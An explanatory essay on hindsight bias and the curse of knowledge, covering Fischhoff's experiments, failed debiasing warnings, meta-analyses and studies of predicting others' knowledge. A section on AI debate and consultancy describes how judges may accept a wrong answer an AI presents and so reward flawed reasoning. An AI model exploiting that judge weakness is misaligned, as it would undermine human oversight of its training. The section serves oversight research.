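# Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge: why warnings fail, and what this means for judges in AI debate

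## What hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge are

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate, because they know it, how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. The curse of knowledge is a closely related bias in which people's own knowledge influences their estimates of what less-informed people think or can work out. Both start from outcome knowledge, which can be knowledge of how a war or an operation ended, or just of the right answer to a quiz question. Researchers have found hindsight bias in medical diagnosis, auditing, labour disputes, sport and court cases. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it.

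### Fischhoff's experiments

The field began with three experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran for his doctorate in Jerusalem and published in 1975. A medical journal reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

In the best-known part of Fischhoff's study, students read about 150 words on a war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited their raids. The British commanders were used to the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The passage stopped before the end of the war. A foresight group then gave a probability to each of four possible endings, adding up to 100%. Four hindsight groups read the same passage with one more sentence saying how the war had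 ended. Each group got a different ending, so only one group read the true one, a British victory. Fischhoff asked these groups too how probable each ending was in light of the passage.

| Ending | Foresight group | Group told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

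Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment with four different events; the other three were a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability when it had been reported to them. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Reporting an ending roughly doubled its odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), and the proportional increase was largest for unlikely endings. But only 2.1% of the hindsight participants gave the reported ending a probability of 100%.

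The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered to the result, and the same fact seemed more or less important depending on the ending. In one version, the foresight group rated the fact that officers had learned caution at 4.28. Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

In the first experiment, Fischhoff had not asked students to set the ending aside. In the second, he told 80 new students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than the foresight group did, and the drop from 10.8 points was not statistically significant. The Gurkha story gave weak results this time (the probability students gave a British victory rose from 29.4% to 29.8%), which Fischhoff could attribute only to sampling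 error. The overall effect came from the other three events. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. These instructions only asked people to ignore the outcome. Explicit warnings, which describe the bias first, came within about two years.

Attempts to replicate the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and a sizeable average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The atlas also lists a failure from 2024, but its summary is worded so much like the Brazilian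 one that the two may be the same study. Given the larger sample in the successful replication and the hundreds of papers that used other materials, there is little doubt that the bias exists, but its size in short written scenarios like these is less certain.

### Two biases and two ways to measure them

Roese and Vohs define hindsight bias as the belief that an event is more predictable once it is known than it was before. In their example, a voter in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of becoming president, but after the election insists that the chance in August was at least 80%. They divide the bias into three parts: misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing the outcome was inevitable ("It had to happen"), and believing one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). A person can show one of these without the others, at least to some extent.

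The term "curse of knowledge" comes from economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, credited it to Robin Hogarth and modeled the idea formally. Economists usually assumed that a seller who knows more than a buyer can still work out what the buyer thinks. Camerer and colleagues argued that people can't do this reliably, because they fail to ignore their extra information even when they would earn more by ignoring it.

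Hindsight bias affects people's estimates of what they themselves thought, or would have thought, before they learned the answer, while the curse of knowledge affects their estimates of what other people think who haven't learned it. Fischhoff's second experiment therefore measured hindsight bias, and his third used the same stories to measure the curse of knowledge. The results were close (9.2 and 8.7 points). He suspected that people guess what others think by asking themselves what they would have thought. Some psychologists use the two names for the same thing. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) applies "the curse of knowledge" both to an eleven-year-old who can't understand why his little sister believes in Santa Claus and to people who have trouble recalling their own earlier views. The distinction is still useful in practice, because people can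 write down their own answer before they learn the truth, but they have to ask an uninformed stranger to find out what that person thinks.

Experimenters mostly use one of two designs. In the *hypothetical design*, people who have been told the answer say how they would have responded without it, and the experimenter compares their responses with those of a foresight group. Fischhoff's second experiment used this design. In the *memory design*, the same people answer, learn the truth and then try to recall their original answer. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth did this with Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events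 that hadn't. The same thing happens with plain facts. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe an experiment in which people learned that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high and then remembered their earlier guesses as closer to 300 than they were.

The hypothetical design measures only a difference between group averages, because nobody in the hindsight group gave a foresight answer to compare. The memory design gives a figure for each person, but anyone who remembers the number they wrote down will show no bias, so the result depends partly on how much people forget.

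### Bias and learning

Someone who learns an outcome often ought to change their beliefs about the world. Fischhoff gave the example of a person who has seen four wars just like the Gurkha war, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, that person should put the Gurkhas' chances of winning the next one above 50%.

Hindsight bias is the mistake of treating new knowledge as if it had been available earlier. Roese and Vohs describe a patient who sues a doctor for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray with an obvious tumour, testifies that the first doctor should have spotted it. It is good medicine to use the later image to treat the patient, but using it to decide what the earlier image showed misrepresents what a doctor could have known at the time.

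The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, thinks this line is drawn in the wrong place. Outsiders rarely have all the evidence that the people involved had, and the outcome is a clue to what the missing evidence was. Even people who have all the evidence are often unsure how strongly it supports a conclusion, and the outcome is a clue to that as well. Suppose you run a statistical analysis of a chemical and a rare cancer, but can't remember which of two formulas is right. One gives a 0.999 probability of cancer after exposure, and the other gives 0.001. You then learn that an exposed person got the cancer. It would be odd not to conclude that 0.999 was probably the right reading of the data all along.

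A short calculation gives the size of the reasonable shift. Let *s* be the true degree to which the evidence supports outcome *H*, and suppose that a person who knew *s* would believe *H* to exactly that degree. Bayes's rule then gives:

E[*s* | *H*] = E[*s*] + Var(*s*) / E[*s*]

The left side is the person's estimate of the support after learning that *H* happened, and E[*s*] is the estimate before. The shift grows with Var(*s*), the person's uncertainty about what the evidence supports, and is zero if the person has no uncertainty. In the cancer example, the estimate rises from 0.5 to about 0.998. When a student first puts an ending at 25%, Fischhoff's average rise of 10.8 points would be justified if the student's uncertainty had a standard deviation of about 16 points. That much uncertainty doesn't seem absurd for someone who has read 150 words about an unfamiliar war.

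So results like those in the table do not by themselves prove bad reasoning, and Fischhoff conceded that his participants might have been learning from the reports. But Hedden's defence has limits, some of which he acknowledges. People can shift their estimates further than the evidence warrants, or shift them because doing so flatters them. The truth of the report also matters. Most of Fischhoff's reports were false, and a student who reasoned perfectly from a false one would still have ended up with a worse idea of what the passage supported. Error is harder to dispute in the memory design, because a person who wrote 40% and remembers 60% has misremembered, however sensibly they reconstructed the number.

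An accident investigation is a harder test. On 17 January 2008, a Boeing 777 from Beijing lost thrust in both engines on its approach to Heathrow and landed about 330 metres short of the runway. According to *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 1/2010* (2010), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the probable cause was soft ice that had built up in the fuel system, come loose and restricted fuel flow at the heat exchangers. The heat exchangers met the certification rules, which did not account for this danger because it was "unrecognised at that time".

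Engineers had worried about ice in fuel since the 1950s, according to *Boeing 777-236ER* by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In 1958 a B-52 bomber lost power and crashed short of a runway in South Dakota after ice clogged the screens of its fuel pumps. But the early research had not identified that ice could build up slowly and then release suddenly, and regulators assumed that the danger was greatest when fuel was coldest. The Heathrow crew had planned to watch for fuel close to freezing, but theirs never got that cold. The ice that mattered sticks to pipes at milder temperatures, between about −5 and −20°C.

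Engineers learned from the 2008 Heathrow accident when they redesigned the heat exchanger, but it would be hindsight bias to say that the 1958 B-52 crash had already shown that accident was coming. A reader who knows about Heathrow notices the ice, the lost power and the short landing in the B-52 case, and overlooks the excess water in the tanks and the lack of a bypass on the pump screens. It is harder to judge whether somebody should have run the right test before Heathrow. Laboratory work after the accident produced the ice build-up with normal amounts of water in the fuel, so an earlier test might well have found it. Whether anyone had good reason to run that test depends on what engineers knew beforehand, which we can learn only from the earlier record. That record is about blocked filters and extreme cold. The accident is a good reason to reread it, as Hedden would say, but the danger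 looks more like something engineers could have discovered than something they had already been shown.

### AI debate and consultancy

People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves face a related problem, because they have to decide how well the evidence supports an answer the system has already given them. Researchers call the general problem of supervising such systems *scalable oversight*. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as one solution in 2018. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debate as two equally capable AI systems arguing for rival answers to a question. A judge, who may be a human or a weaker model, isn't told which answer is correct and tries to work out which system is defending it.

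Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer and no opponent replies, though in some versions the judge can ask questions. Experimenters have often made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, but in "open" consultancy the AI picks the answer itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI has the same structure, since a person usually looks at one model's answer and decides whether to accept it.

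In *proposer-critic debate*, one AI proposes and defends an answer and a second AI agrees or disagrees with it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used this order:

1. The proposer produces an answer.
2. The critic reads it and commits to agreeing or disagreeing before any speeches.
3. Both give two rounds of speeches, and neither sees the other's speech for a round until that round is over.
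4. The judge reads the problem, the answer and the whole exchange, and rules the answer correct or incorrect.

The judge gives no opinion before the answer appears, so the verdict can't be compared with anything like a foresight judgment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* does take account of judges' beliefs before the debate, much as a memory design would.

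There is also a mathematical case for this kind of format. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a version where, for suitable classes of problem, the proposer has a winning strategy exactly when its answer is correct. A trained system may not find that strategy, and the result assumes a judge who can tell whether the arguments prove the answer.

Fischhoff's students believed they knew how the war had ended, while a judge in an AI debate knows only that an AI is defending a claim. Only experiments can show whether seeing a proposed answer has a similar effect to knowing the outcome. The question matters because developers can use the judge's verdicts for training, rewarding a model when the judge accepts its answer. Elasky and colleagues note that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, but accepting a wrong one, a false endorsement, reinforces flawed reasoning.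 If a judge accepts a wrong answer because having already read it makes it seem well supported, the model is still rewarded.

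## Experiments that warned people about the bias

In 1975, Fischhoff had only asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. People ought to have a better chance of avoiding the bias if they know that it exists, which way it pushes them and what might counter it. Fischhoff (1976) gave participants this information in the last of three experiments in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*. The three experiments used 322 paid volunteers in total. The US Defense Department funded the work, which a psychology journal published in 1977. Fischhoff was thinking partly of intelligence analysts, who will undervalue a report if they feel they knew its contents all along, and may stop looking for more information.

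### Fischhoff's quiz questions

Fischhoff now used quiz questions from almanacs and encyclopedias instead of histories. Each had two possible answers. One, for example, asked whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In the first experiment, 120 people in three groups answered 75 questions and gave the probability that each of their answers was right. They then went straight on to a second set of 25. The memory group saw old questions again, now with the right answers circled, and were asked to repeat their original responses. A comparison group did the same without the circles, which let Fischhoff measure ordinary forgetting. The third group followed the hypothetical design, with 25 new questions whose right answers were circled.

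The hypothetical group showed a clear bias. On 19 of the 25 questions, they thought they would have given the right answer a higher probability than uninformed people actually gave it. The memory group had little opportunity to show the bias, because they had just written their responses and remembered most of them. But their few errors tended in the expected direction. In 52 of the 79 choices they misremembered, they had chosen the wrong answer but remembered choosing the right one, compared with 40 of 86 in the comparison group.

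For the second experiment, Fischhoff put an hour of unrelated tasks between the two parts and added questions that mislead most people. Each of the 93 participants rated only one of each question's two answers, from 0 to 100%, so he could look at right and wrong answers separately. Uninformed people rated the right answers 54.9% on average. The memory group remembered rating them 60.5%, and the hypothetical group thought they would have rated them 64.5%.

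One misleading question asked whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. The right answer is Chinese, but people who hadn't seen the answer gave "Chinese" an average probability of 13.4% and "Persian" 83.8%. The memory group remembered having given "Chinese" 24.7%. The hypothetical group, who had seen the right answer, thought they would have given it 32.1% and "Persian" only 54.2%. They could tell that the question was hard, since they still favoured the wrong answer, but they badly underestimated how hard. Surprising answers like this one produced the largest bias. Easy questions could produce almost none, because uninformed people were already nearly certain of the answer. For example, they were 98.6% sure that Snow White had seven dwarfs and not three.

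### The warning

In the third experiment, 109 new volunteers first answered 75 questions without help. They then saw 27 more, including the 25 from the second experiment, with the right answers circled. Fischhoff asked everyone to respond to these as they would have without the answers. For 39 people, this was the only instruction. Another 34 also read an exhortation, which stressed that their responses were extremely important and asked for as much attention as they could give. The remaining 36 read a warning about the bias.

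Fischhoff's labels are confusing, because he called the exhorted group "hypothetical-warning" and the group that got the real warning "hypothetical-debiasing". He used the exhorted group as a control, to test whether any improvement in the warned group came from the warning's content or just its serious tone.

Fischhoff told people that earlier participants had exaggerated how much they would have known, which might be called an "I-knew-it-all-along" effect. He gave the example of a question about what "adaptive radiation" means in biology. Uninformed people had given each of the two answers 50%, but people who knew the right answer thought they would have given it about 60%. Fischhoff asked his readers to do everything they could to avoid this bias, without overcorrecting. He explained that one reason for it is that people who know the right answer find it hard to imagine believing the wrong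 one. He therefore advised them to look for reasons they might have had for the wrong answer and try to see how it could have fitted in.

| Group | Right answers | Bias (points too high) | Wrong answers | Bias (points too low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 52.6% | – | 47.9% | – |
| Knew the answers | 62.2% | 9.6 | 39.6% | 8.3 |
| Knew the answers, with exhortation | 61.8% | 9.2 | 40.7% | 7.2 |
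| Knew the answers, with warning | 63.1% | 10.5 | 40.3% | 7.6 |

The warned group was slightly more biased than the first group on right answers and slightly less biased on wrong ones. On average across both kinds of answer, these two groups were each off by about 9 points, and the exhorted group was off by 8.2.

This failure is worse than it looks because the adaptive radiation example had shown people a bias of 10 points in each direction, close to the real size of the bias in this experiment. As a group, the participants didn't even mechanically subtract 10 points for every right answer and add 10 for every wrong one, which would have removed most of the average error without any insight into their own earlier state of mind.

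The warning didn't help with surprising answers either. For each group, Fischhoff fitted a line through the 27 questions, relating what people thought they would have said to what uninformed people had said. For a right answer as surprising as Aladdin's nationality, the line gives about 34% in both the first group and the warned group, against a true figure of 13.4%. The exhorted group's line gives 26%, which is closer, but it is too high on easy questions, where the other groups were nearly accurate. Fischhoff did not test whether this difference was more than noise.

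### What the experiment could have missed

Fischhoff wrote that the warning "clearly" failed, but he reported no statistical test comparing the warned and unwarned groups. Volunteers were also not randomly assigned, because their group depended on the session time they chose, and he ran the warned group last in case word of the bias got out.

The uninformed figures came from the second experiment, in which 68 people had answered the same questions. A bad baseline would distort the size of the bias, but it couldn't hide a difference between the three groups, because Fischhoff compared them all with the same baseline. The volunteers in the two experiments also seem to have been much alike. On the 25 questions that both experiments used, people who knew the answers and got no extra instruction gave the right ones 64.4% in the second experiment and 63.7% in the third.

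The small number of people is more serious. The second experiment allows a rough estimate of what such a study could detect, because Fischhoff counted how many of each person's 25 responses fell on the biased side of the uninformed average. The mean was 16.3, with a standard deviation of 3.7. Without any bias, about half the responses, or 12.5, should fall on that side, so the bias amounts to about 3.8 responses per person. If people in the third experiment varied as much, the standard error of the difference between groups of 39 and 36 is:

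3.7 × √(1/39 + 1/36) ≈ 0.86 responses

To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, a study needs a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 2.4 responses, or a little over 60% of the bias. An experiment of this size would fail to detect a warning's effect about two times in five if the warning halved the bias, and about four times in five if it removed a quarter of the bias.

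The observed difference was close to zero, though, and not just short of significance. The margin of error was about 45% of the bias either way, so the result is hard to reconcile with a warning that removes most of the bias but quite compatible with one that removes a fifth or a quarter. It is fair to say that the warning failed to solve the problem, but the experiment can't show that warnings do nothing.

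### Feedback, blurred faces and money

Other psychologists soon tried other ways to weaken the bias. In 1978, Wood asked some people to respond as other students would and others to respond as they themselves had. *Hindsight bias: An interaction of automatic and motivational factors?* (Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 1988) reports that the change in perspective made no difference to the bias. Wood did find that the bias grew when people saw the correct answers more often.

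A single paragraph of instructions might be too little to reduce the bias. Pohl and Hell went further in their 1996 paper, *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing*. Their participants took the test repeatedly and got feedback on their performance, but did not become significantly less biased. This is harder to explain away than Fischhoff's result, because people usually learn to correct a systematic error through practice with feedback.

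Warnings have also failed in a visual task. In 2004 Harley, Carlsen and Loftus showed people heavily blurred photographs of celebrities that slowly sharpened, and asked them to name each face as early as possible. Once they knew who it was, they picked the level of blur at which they had recognised the face, or at which another person would. They chose blurrier pictures than people had actually needed to recognise the faces, and the error was larger for faces that had been hard to recognise. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, list this among the studies in which describing the bias and asking people to avoid it did not reduce it.

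Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with money at stake. First, 97 people judged whether blurred photographs contained a human. Sixty others then estimated how many of the 97 had said yes to each photograph, and could earn up to $10 for accuracy on top of a $10 fee. Before estimating, 20 of them saw the sharp photograph, 20 only read whether a human was present, and 20 were told nothing. Among photographs that the 97 had found equally convincing, estimates were higher when a human was actually present, by about 35 percentage points in the first group, 18 in the second and 8 in the third. Substantial bias therefore remained despite the payment, but without an unpaid group for comparison, we can't tell whether payment reduced it. In a later experiment, showing the estimators where the uninformed viewers had been looking did reduce the bias.

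Hell and colleagues compared people who were offered a bonus for accurate memory with people who were not. They asked 60 biology students in Konstanz 88 numerical questions, such as the length of a hundred-mark note. The students also wrote a short reason for half of their estimates ("as long as my purse", for example). They saw the correct answers to half the questions right after responding and the other half a week later, and then tried to reproduce their original estimates. For 28 of the 59 students with usable data, the last booklet promised an extra 25 marks to the three students with the most accurate memories, more than the basic fee of 18 marks.

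The researchers measured bias as how far the remembered answer had shifted from the original answer towards the correct one, as a percentage of the original error. If a student guesses 15 cm, learns that the note is 15.9 cm long and then remembers guessing 15.3 cm, the bias is 33%, because the answer has shifted by 0.3 cm and the original error was 0.9 cm.

Overall, students with the bonus were less biased, but not significantly so. The effect of the bonus depended significantly on two other factors. Without a bonus, students showed more bias on questions whose answers they had learned just before the memory test, and the bonus removed this difference. The bonus also reduced bias, but only for estimates for which students had written no reason. The bias averaged 12% for those estimates and 3% for estimates with a written reason, which left little for extra effort to reduce. Hell and colleagues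 concluded that people can recover a faint memory of their first response if they try hard enough.

If so, money and exhortations should help more in a memory design than in a hypothetical one. Fischhoff's 34 exhorted participants had never answered the 27 questions before they saw the answers, so however hard they tried, they had no memory to recover. But the evidence for the bonus is too weak to rely on heavily. It comes from one experiment with 59 students, in which the bonus had no significant effect of its own, and the researchers made sense of that result using interactions they had not specifically predicted.

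Telling people that the correct answer they received was false does counter the bias fairly reliably. In *I knew it all along*, Hasher, Attig and Alba (1981) failed to discredit the answers in their first experiment, and the bias appeared as usual. In the second they succeeded, and the bias broke down. This suggests that people can retain their original judgment after receiving new information. But in most practical cases the outcome is true, so the method would require a convincing lie about what happened, as Wu and colleagues note.

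### The Konstanz study of forensic professionals

A recent experiment seems to contradict Fischhoff. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (2025), Weber, Albrecht and colleagues asked 52 first-year psychology students and 49 professionals who work with offenders to read half a page about a young man convicted of murdering his mother. The description made him seem a rather low risk. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated his likelihood of reoffending as of his release from prison. One group received no further information. A second was told that he had gone on to commit a violent offence. A third was told this too, but was instructed to disregard it because nobody could have known it at the time.

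| Group | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome | 57 | 45 |
| Outcome | 78 | 50 |
| Outcome, with instruction to disregard it | 64 | 45 |

Among students, knowing the outcome raised the rating by 21 points, and the instruction cut this to about 7. Weber and colleagues called the instruction effective because the students who received it did not differ significantly from those who weren't told the outcome. With groups of only 16 and 17 people, that is weak support. After the researchers adjusted for gender, the remaining bias was 6 points, with a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points either way, so substantial bias could remain. It is more informative to compare the two groups that knew the outcome. The published averages and standard deviations give a difference of 14.5 points between them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 27. The instruction probably helped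 these students, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The Konstanz instruction also differed from Fischhoff's warning. Weber and colleagues describe it as a way of raising awareness of the bias, but it only told people to leave the outcome out. Fischhoff told everyone in his 1976 experiment to do that, including the group without a warning, and found that also describing the bias added nothing. In Konstanz, the students who knew the outcome and got no instruction may well have thought they were supposed to use it, since it is good evidence about how dangerous the man was. Some of the 14.5 points may therefore come from a clearer question and not from better resistance to bias. The debriefing fits this explanation, as it gave no sign that the instruction raised awareness. Only 37% of the students said they were aware of cognitive bias in forensic work, and the share did not differ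 significantly between the groups.

A better comparison is Fischhoff's second experiment of 1975, in which asking people to ignore the ending did not significantly reduce the bias. The Konstanz instruction also gave a reason to disregard the outcome, and it came just before the rating. Weber and colleagues think it worked because of this timing and its close fit to the task. They may be right, but one case and 35 students are too few to be sure. Weber and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Scurich and colleagues, in which special training did not reduce hindsight bias among ordinary adults judging possible signs of child abuse. Experiments with mock jurors have also had mixed results.

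The professionals showed no significant bias with or without the instruction, and 85% of them said they knew about cognitive bias in forensic work. Their training may have worked as a permanent warning, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimate of their bias, 5 points, has a margin of error of about 15, so their bias could be nearly as large as the students'. The researchers analysed the two samples separately, and a rough test of the difference between students' and professionals' bias is not significant (p is about 0.08). The professionals were also older, more often male and more used to having lawyers and colleagues challenge their assessments, any of which could matter more than having heard of the bias.

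### What the meta-analyses found

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate how much bias there is to remove. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, which they called small. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 27% of people, and possibly none, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

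Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). This is close to the correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size. With an effect of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome rates it higher than about 65% of people who don't. The shift is modest for one person, but it goes in the same direction for nearly every group that psychologists have tested, so averaging many people's judgments won't remove it.

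Both analyses found that almanac questions produce larger effects than other materials, and Fischhoff tested his warning on almanac questions. A larger bias might leave more room for a warning to reduce it, or it might be harder to reduce. Either way, his result may not carry over unchanged to medical or legal cases.

Guilbault and colleagues also compared studies that tried to change the bias with studies that didn't. Attempts to increase it succeeded on average, but studies that tried to reduce it did not find smaller effects than the rest. This is the broadest evidence that the usual remedies have little effect, but it has two weaknesses. First, it pools very different remedies, from warnings to considering the opposite, so the average could hide one that works. Second, it compares different studies, and researchers who want to reduce a bias have good reason to pick materials that produce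 a strong one. A remedy that brought that strong bias down to the usual level would look useless.

In the abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that warnings have "no discernible effect", but in the accompanying summary for the general public he writes "little effect". The second wording fits the evidence better. Warnings that describe the bias have failed with quiz questions and with blurred faces, and adding practice with feedback did not help, but the central experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Fischhoff is a little more hopeful about helping people reconstruct how things looked to them beforehand, which he thinks "might help".

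## Predicting what less-informed people think

In most of the experiments with warnings, people estimated what they themselves had thought or would have thought. When people estimate what others think, researchers can ask those others, compare the estimates with their answers, and pay participants for accuracy. Payment matters to economists, who tend to expect people to drop a habit once it costs them money.

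### A measure of the curse of knowledge

Camerer and colleagues started from a rule in probability theory, the law of iterated expectations. Suppose two people want to forecast a quantity *X*, such as a company's earnings. One has the information *I*₀. The other has *I*₁, which contains everything in *I*₀ and something more. The less-informed person's best forecast is E(*X* | *I*₀), the expected value of *X* given *I*₀. If the better-informed person has to guess that forecast, the law gives the best guess:

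E[E(*X* | *I*₀) | *I*₁] = E(*X* | *I*₀)

The better-informed person should ignore the extra information when predicting the other person's forecast of *X*. The information may predict *X* very well, but the other person hasn't seen it, so it can't have influenced their forecast.

People with the curse of knowledge break this rule by guessing somewhere between the uninformed forecast and their own. Camerer and colleagues described such guesses with a single parameter, *w*:

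guess = *w* × E(*X* | *I*₁) + (1 − *w*) × E(*X* | *I*₀)

Someone with a *w* of 0 follows the law. Someone with a *w* of 1 behaves as if everybody else had the extra information too. Suppose that people who read a report on a company forecast earnings of $4.00 a share on average, and that the company really earned $5.00. A person who knows the real figure guesses that the readers' average forecast was $4.40. Then:

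*w* = (4.40 − 4.00) / (5.00 − 4.00) = 0.40

The guess lies 40% of the way from the readers' forecast to the truth.

The same scale applies to Fischhoff's third experiment of 1975, in which students who knew how a story ended guessed the answers of students who didn't. With four possible endings, the average probability of an ending is 25%, and a student who fully believed the reported ending could have put it at 100%, which is 75 points higher. Knowing the ending raised the guesses by 8.7 points, so *w* was about 0.12 (8.7/75).

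The measure becomes unreliable when the uninformed forecast is nearly right. If the company in the example had earned $4.05, a guess of $4.10 would give a *w* of 2, although the guess is only ten cents from the uninformed forecast.

### Forecasts of company earnings

Camerer and colleagues saw three reasons why an economist might dismiss the earlier psychology experiments. The participants had no money at stake, they never found out how accurate they were, and they didn't have to compete in a market with people who were less biased.

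To test these objections, the researchers gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports on eight real but little-known companies. The reports covered each company's earnings in the 1970s and its prospects for 1980. The students forecast the 1980 earnings and received a dollar for every forecast within 10% of the actual figure. The researchers then showed other people the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added.

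Of these informed people, 19 business students in Chicago guessed the first group's average forecast for each company, earning a dollar for each guess within 10% of it. Another 13 did the same but learned the true average after each guess. Two groups of nine Wharton students traded assets instead. Each asset paid its holder the first group's average forecast, so a trader who overestimated that forecast risked paying too much. Traders could also sell assets they didn't own, which let them profit when prices were too high.

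One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how the extra information could mislead. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would probably have a smaller impact in 1980. The 30 cents stand out to someone who knows the 1980 figure because they explain almost the whole increase. That person could easily assume that the first readers also added 30 cents to the 1979 figure, though those readers had no particular reason to pick out the remark about the acquisition.

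The people who guessed alone were biased even though they could earn money for accuracy. The study had no unpaid group, so we can't tell whether the money reduced the bias. The 13 people who got feedback were no less biased overall than the 19 who didn't, but these groups were small. For any one company, feedback would have needed to shift the guesses by about a full standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

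The traders' final guesses of the first group's average showed about half as much bias as the guesses of people who worked alone, and prices settled between the uninformed forecast and the actual earnings. The reduction in bias was significant for three of the eight companies (for one of them only on a one-sided test), and for two companies the traders were slightly more biased. The comparison also wasn't randomised. The traders came from a different university, had taken part in market experiments before, and guessed three times per company.

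Camerer and colleagues suggest that less biased traders had a rough idea that they were less biased and traded more, so the others could learn from their bids. Traders who were less biased than the median made 55.8% of the bids, offers and acceptances, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to rank themselves by the accuracy of their guesses, traders did fairly well, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.78 in the two groups. But by then they had seen their results, so they probably knew less about their own bias while they were trading. A share of 55.8% also seems small for an effect that halved the bias, and Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that it is small. The evidence that trading reduces the bias is therefore better than the evidence about how it does so.

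### Tunes, anagrams and puzzles

Judging arguments is a different task from pricing assets. A judge who has seen the proposed answer may wonder whether the argument for it would convince a person who hadn't. To decide, the judge has to estimate how obvious something is, and some experiments have tested this more directly.

The best-known experiment is one that Newton ran in 1990, which Collins describes in *Asymmetric information and the curse of knowledge*. Students picked a song from a list of 25 well-known ones and tapped out its rhythm for a listener. They predicted that listeners would recognise half of the songs, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. Tappers can hardly help hearing the tune in their heads, while listeners hear only the taps. But people may be too optimistic about such tasks in general, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the error came from knowing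 the tune.

Kelley and Jacoby's 1996 experiment with anagrams put people in a position closer to a judge's. As Koriat and Bjork (2005) describe it, people who had just solved an anagram predicted quite well how difficult others would find it, but people who had the solution in front of them predicted much less accurately. Both groups knew the solution, but only those who had worked it out had felt how hard it was to find. A judge who reads a question and a proposed answer together misses that experience too. Koriat and Bjork argue that students make a similar mistake about themselves when they study a question next to its answer and then predict how well they will do on a test that shows only the question.

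*Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) measured how accurately people, with and without knowing the solution to a puzzle, predict how others will do on it. The researchers showed 66 business students short clips in which two nearly identical pictures alternated. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow was missing from one picture. Such differences are hard to find but obvious once you know them. For each clip, the students guessed what percentage of their classmates would spot the difference without help, and they could earn up to $10 for an accurate guess.

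| | Share of classmates who would spot the difference |
|---|---|
| Actual share | 20% |
| Average guess without the solution | 30% |
| Average guess with the solution | 58% |

Both guesses were too high, but knowing the solution made the error almost four times as large. The 13 students who spotted a difference by themselves also guessed too high, at 63% on average. This seems to conflict with the anagram experiment, but the group was very small and included only students who had found the task easy. People can also be good at telling which puzzles are harder and still overestimate how many people will solve them.

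The students often didn't realise that knowing the solution would make predictions worse. For one clip, they could give up a 50-cent bonus to see the solution before guessing. Of the 66 students, 19 did so, and none of them earned anything from their guesses. In another experiment, people predicted how long a student would need to solve a puzzle, and only some of the predictors knew the solution. When 53 students chose whether to share the earnings of an informed or an uninformed predictor, 33 chose the informed one, though informed predictors earned less on average.

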